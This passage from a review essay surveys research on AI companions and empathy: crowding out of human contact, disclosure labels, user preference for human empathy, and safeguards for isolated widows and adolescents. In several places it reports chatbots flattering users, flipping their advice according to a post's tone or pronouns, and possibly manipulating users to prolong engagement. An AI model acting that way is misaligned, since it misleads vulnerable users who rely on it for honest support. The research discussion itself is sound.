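|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Negligible | Negligible |

Because topics were assigned at random, the differences between groups are experimental evidence that confiding in a chatbot makes people more inclined to do so again. There was no separate control group, but the group given non-personal topics serves the same purpose, since an outside event such as a holiday would have affected everyone. This is the closest these studies come to showing that chatbot use causes crowding out, although people's stated preferences may not match what they do when they are upset.

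The results support the paper's title less well. The researchers gave participants in the personal group a personal topic every day, so these participants did not stumble into personal conversations. Those who kept to impersonal topics, as someone drafting an email might, barely changed. The trial therefore shows what happens once people confide in a chatbot, but it doesn't show that ordinary tasks lead them to confide. For that step, Shi and colleagues rely largely on an analysis of posts in a Reddit community for people with AI companions.

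Together, the two papers also show that dependence has separate parts, so someone could come to prefer a chatbot as a confidant without feeling that they need it. People in the personal conversations scored lower than the open-ended group on Fang and colleagues' scale of emotional dependence, which measures need for the chatbot and distress without it, but their desire to confide in humans weakened more.

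### Disclosure, well-being and time with people

Inzlicht's warnings are most relevant to people who already have AI companions. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner."

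Intensive use went with higher well-being overall. At the same intensity of use, people who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48, where zero would mean no link). The gap was wider among those who disclosed more about themselves (β = −0.38 for the combination), though disclosure between people usually has the opposite effect. The disclosure result disappeared, however, when the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions of their chatbots.

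These findings are all correlational, and the survey was taken at a single point in time. People with fewer close friends were more likely to seek companionship from the app, and 18% of the high-disclosure conversations touched on suicidal thoughts. People may well have confided in the app because they were already miserable, rather than the reverse. Diyi Yang, who leads the laboratory, went beyond the data when she said in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) that "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI."

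The same team then tested crowding out more directly in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The indirect link between chatbot use and well-being, through time with people, was small, at about −0.02. The researchers measured time with people only at the follow-up, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use reduced that time or whether people who already had less company turned to chatbots. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and disclose more to them a year later, which fits a cycle of growing reliance, but 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

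Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found a different pattern among more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Over 12 months, increased use of chatbots for company predicted more emotional isolation. It did not predict a significant fall on a broader measure of social connection, although feeling less connected did predict more chatbot use. These results are consistent with habituation, which would lead people to feel less close to the friends they still have. But the study measured isolation with a single question, the data are observational, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. A better test would be to have users rate the same friends' support before and after months with a companion, which none of these researchers did.

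They also did not test whether people who rely on AI get worse at comforting others. Inzlicht told Nuance in 2025 that he had seen no evidence of this yet, and he wondered how much it would matter. He said that many people can no longer read a map, but fewer of them get lost. He accepted that weaker empathic skills could cause awkward moments in real life. Those moments may matter more than the map comparison suggests, because people can't easily stop to consult a phone while comforting a crying friend.

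## Proposed safeguards and the skeptics' answers

In scattered passages, Inzlicht and his coauthors ask companies to tell users of AI companions that the empathy comes from a machine. They also want empathy to come with moral discernment, and they want people to keep some friction in their lives. They think companions suit some people much better than others, and Inzlicht does not propose banning them.

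### Telling users that it is a machine

Inzlicht and his coauthors want disclosure on moral grounds, but it also matters how much of the comfort survives it.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak tested this with real recipients in a 2024 experiment, which Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) recount in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, sometimes with a false label saying which had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and understood, but participants gave lower ratings to replies labeled as AI.

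Perry, her doctoral student Matan Rubin and their colleagues had AI write every reply to isolate the effect of the label. Across nine studies with over 6,000 people, participants found a reply more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written it, according to Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025). The preference was strongest for replies that stressed shared feeling and care. That may be why Inzlicht's team found that emotion sharing helped recipients least when it came from a chatbot, since they had little reason to believe the chatbot shared their feelings.

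Participants also thought less of a "human" reply if they suspected AI had helped write it. People who secretly use ChatGPT for condolence notes may therefore make other people's notes a little less believable.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht studied whether people would choose replies from a human or an AI. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, picked a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and received a real reply from that source. In the fourth, they described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each and later received replies to one or two of them.

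| Study | Participants | Situations | Human writers | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Imagined, painful | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Imagined, painful | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Imagined, good and bad | Selected laypeople and crisis volunteers | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 | Participants' own | Online panel members | 58.4% | 0.26 |

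The leads are in points on a seven-point scale, measuring overall quality in the first study and feeling heard in the others. People tended to choose human empathy but rated the AI's replies higher, which the authors call the "AI empathy choice paradox." But about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time.

The ratings warrant caution because participants rated only replies from the source they had picked. In the fourth study, the human and the AI responded to different situations. If people kept their worst troubles for a human, the human writers had a harder task. Those writers were also strangers, and Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that a friend's empathy might compare differently.

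The same experiments partly support Perry's claim that recipients value effort. Replies that seemed to take more effort made people feel more heard, and in the second and third studies this link was stronger for human replies. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have been answering as if the AI were a person.

On this evidence, companies can disclose that a companion is an AI and still provide much of the comfort, though not all of it. Disclosure also lets people act on their preference for a human. It is unknown whether a label matters more or less after a year of daily conversation. Inzlicht and Perry's joint review covers 23 studies, many of them short-term, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*.

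Sherry Turkle, an MIT psychologist, thinks disclosure does not go far enough. She told Kane, DelViscio and colleagues in *Are AI chatbots making us less human?* that she has studied how computers change people's ideas of themselves for more than four decades. Cooperman's (2026) review of her book *Artificial Intimacy*, which has the same title as the book, quotes her as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception." On this view, a notice at the start of a chat does not stop the program from deceiving the user each time it later says "I."

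Turkle's objection to the word "I" seems weak, since the narrator of a novel uses it without deceiving anyone. Her objection is much stronger against sentences such as "I missed you," which claim a feeling. A developer could remove those sentences and keep the pronoun. Even so, disclosure would not protect users from flattery.

### A companion that disagrees

The 2024 article asks for moral discernment, citing a news story about a man who, according to his widow, died by suicide after talking with a chatbot. It leaves open whether AI is capable of such discernment.

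Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives some reason for doubt. It describes research in which changing the pronouns or tone of a post about a personal conflict could flip a model's advice. A companion that changes its advice for such reasons lacks discernment, even if it often disagrees with the user.

More disagreement could make things worse. Suppose a woman asks whether she overreacted by leaving the house when her partner shouted at her. If this has happened once, the chatbot might usefully ask what he was upset about. If he has been threatening her for months, the same question could make her more likely to stay with him. The chatbot may not have the information to distinguish these cases, and a general instruction to push back would not supply it.

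AI can also preserve friction by sending users back to other people, which doesn't require it to judge who is right in a quarrel. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes ElliQ, a social robot that prompts people to contact their loved ones and keep up their routines. It also describes a study in which AI suggested improvements to messages that peer supporters were writing on a mental health platform. The resulting messages often seemed more empathic than messages people wrote alone.

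Few companies are likely to sell a companion that disagrees with its user. Ayrin came to dislike a flattering chatbot, but Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred one, and flattery may sell better at first. A robot like ElliQ has a better chance when a relative is the buyer, since a daughter may want her father to phone his friends even if he would rather chat with the robot. A company that earns money from the time people spend on its app has less reason to suggest that they phone anyone.

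Turkle answers this proposal by arguing that chatbots "provide mirrors rather than relationships." Cooperman adds that real friends have tiresome needs of their own and expect people to hear and address them. A chatbot can be programmed to object, but it needs nothing from its user. A disagreeable companion would therefore give users the corrective feedback that Zohar and colleagues want, but little practice in compromising or listening.

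Perry has come close to Inzlicht's position on social friction. Her commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026) appeared in *Science* on the same day as Cheng and colleagues' study, a month after *Against frictionless AI*. The Miami Herald (2026) quoted her as saying that through social frictions "relationships deepen and moral understanding develops." Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht hold much the same view. Perry and Inzlicht still disagree about what a machine's empathy is worth, but both now defend the discomfort of dealing with people.

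### The widow and the adolescent

Zohar and colleagues think the value of an AI companion depends on who uses it. Their examples include an 85-year-old widow without family or friends, people confined to their homes by disability, and people in cognitive decline. They write that denying these people AI companions "would be cruel." They think an adolescent still learning how to form friendships and romantic relationships has more to lose, and compare the adolescent's case to schools making students show their work even though calculators exist.

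The example of the widow is also the closest these papers come to answering critics who overlook people with no one to turn to. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Joshua Wenger similarly suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available, although his experiments offered a choice between a human and an AI. This is a good argument against a ban. Perry's finding that people will wait days or weeks for a human reply is little help to those who have nobody to reply to them.

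Zohar and colleagues' own examples make the rule harder to apply. Someone with dementia may forget that the companion is a machine, however often it tells them, so disclosure won't work for some of the people Zohar and colleagues most want to help. A companion might also be the only comfort available to an isolated fifteen-year-old, but he is at the age when he most needs practice with people.

Perry says socially isolated people and the young are among those most at risk from an AI that always agrees, because it can trap them in an echo chamber. Zohar and colleagues see isolation as a reason to provide a companion. Both can be right. An isolated widow, for example, has the most to gain from a companion, but she also has nobody to notice if it starts selling her things. That would be a reason to put stricter safeguards on companions for isolated people rather than withhold them.

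Turkle worries about children even before adolescence. She describes an eight-year-old in Chicago who talks to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT on the same phone, and regards them as the same kind of thing. This is only one case, but an "AI" label may mean less to a child who has not yet learned why the difference between a person and an AI matters.

The most serious challenge to the widow case is that her isolation may depend partly on AI itself. Shastry, Fernandes and Gray (2025) argue in *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* that kindness depends on people exchanging empathy, and that AI will lead them to seek and offer less of it. People will turn to a chatbot because asking another person for empathy is an imposition and often brings unwanted advice. Those who would have comforted them will gladly let the chatbot do it, because comforting people is hard work. If the widow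 did have a son, he might phone less often once he knew that a chatbot was talking to her every evening.

This argument uses Inzlicht's own research against him, since he and Cameron had shown that people avoid the effort of empathizing. The choice studies offer some reassurance, because most participants still leaned toward a human. But participants chose a human by clicking on a deck, without having to wake a friend or admit to needing help. If Shastry and colleagues are right about the burden of asking for help, people may choose AI more often in real life.

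### From norms to rules

These proposals are not specific enough for a company to know what to build. Inzlicht and his coauthors do not specify whether a companion should disclose its nature once or in every session, or whether it may say that it misses the user. They give no test for moral discernment and no acceptable failure rate. They set no minimum age and do not explain how an app would identify isolated users, or who would be responsible if it guessed wrong.

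The proposals come from short opinion articles, which are not meant to be specifications. Some of the tests they lack already exist in other studies. An auditor could check each app for manipulation with De Freitas and colleagues' farewell test, and for flattery with Cheng and colleagues' forum posts. Neither test would show what rate is acceptable, but a regulator could set a limit.

Age is the easiest risk factor to write into law. In 2026, US legislators introduced a bill to put parents in charge of how children and teenagers interact with chatbots, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Parents may still not know what their child confides to a chatbot, and a similar rule could not easily identify adults at risk, such as a lonely widow.

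### Which premise divides them

Shastry and colleagues share Inzlicht's concern that easy empathy could make people less satisfied with each other, as does Turkle. Shastry's group also judges empathic AI by its effects on people, as Inzlicht does, but disagrees with him about what those effects will be. They expect AI to replace human empathy, while he hopes it will fill a gap. They partly share his hope, since they make an exception for AI that people use only to reinforce human empathy.

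Turkle rejects a different premise of Inzlicht's, that a person who feels cared for has gained something, whatever produced the feeling. She thinks the feeling rests on a pretense, and that a more convincing pretense is more dangerous. She also claims that chatbots optimized for empathy and engagement did the most harm "in case after case." Cases can show that such harm happens, but not how common it is or whether other chatbots would have done better.

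Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton University, distinguishes "thin" from "thick" empathy. Like Perry's argument, the distinction draws on the burden of giving empathy. Crockett has also argued in the *Guardian* that contests in which AI beats people at empathy are rigged. A written exchange leaves out facial expressions and tone of voice, which are central when people comfort each other.

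Inzlicht finds the use of artificial tasks a strange reason to dismiss the studies, since psychologists use the same tasks to study people. He is right that a written test compares written replies fairly, and many people do type to their companions. But winning such a test does not make a chatbot better than a friend, as Crockett argues. They also disagree about corporate control of AI, which Inzlicht considers a problem that regulation and open-source models could address, not a reason to doubt the science.

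Ethan Landes and Jim Everett of the University of Kent take a middle position. In *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, they call a chatbot's empathy fake but argue that it could help people develop real empathy. A nursing student might practice on a chatbot that plays a frightened patient and has hidden instructions to raise certain topics. The empathy the student developed this way would be just as genuine, much as five dollars are worth the same however someone got them.

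Landes and Everett agree with Inzlicht that AI can write moving replies and that users must know their source. They object to his treating empathy as a means of making people feel better, which they fear would turn it into a commodity bought from technology companies. They admit their own proposal has a similar weakness, since companies could also sell empathy training by subscription. They think casual use of a chatbot is very unlikely to make anyone more empathic, because moral growth takes directed effort.

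Inzlicht replies to this line of criticism with Wenger, Cameron and Orlandi in a chapter for the same book, edited by Perry and Cameron. They deny that either human or AI empathy is essentially superior and prefer to ask what each offers in a particular situation. This approach suits the widow's case well. It is a weaker answer to Landes and Everett, who worry about what happens to empathy in general when people start to compare suppliers.

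### When opposition is moral

Inzlicht has also studied opposition to AI, and he criticizes some of AI's critics as well as the technology. In March 2026, he discussed two of his new papers on the *Decoding the Gurus* podcast, in the episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht*. One was *Against frictionless AI*, and the other argued that some people oppose AI as a matter of non-negotiable moral values. The episode's notes also link to his newsletter essay *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*.

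Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes the research team's summary of the second paper, which Inzlicht wrote with his doctoral student Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and four others. They analyzed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI was moralized, or treated as a matter of right and wrong, slightly more than vaccines and genetically modified food. Moralization rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

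The team then surveyed representative samples of Americans. Few opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if AI proved safe and beneficial. People who moralized one use, such as AI art, tended to moralize others, including legal tools and romantic companions, so a single underlying attitude best explained the answers. In a later grading task, people who had moralized AI more were less willing to use it even when it would have benefited them.

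In his summary for Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?*, Inzlicht concludes that "a meaningful slice of AI opposition is moral." The surveys support that conclusion and suggest that evidence of benefits will not persuade everyone. A single attitude toward all uses of AI is harder to interpret. It could be a gut reaction that people later justify, but someone who objects to how companies build AI would also object to every use of it.

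None of this refutes the critics, because how firmly people hold a belief does not show whether it is true. Someone who thinks it is wrong to read a partner's diary would probably still think so if reading it did no harm. Turkle's objection to deception likewise does not depend on harm, so a promise that AI is safe and beneficial does not answer it.

Inzlicht's own case for disclosure also has this form. He and his coauthors make no exception for people who would feel better not knowing, though the label experiments suggest such people exist. Yet Inzlicht thinks people should moralize as little as possible and, when they do moralize, should let evidence change their moral views.

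Oldemburgo de Mello does not treat the finding as a refutation either. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she accepts that opposing AI on principle, whatever its results, could be a reasonable position, and then asks whether it is. Shastry and colleagues make a different kind of criticism. They predict that people will stop asking each other for comfort, which researchers can test without knowing how anyone feels about AI.
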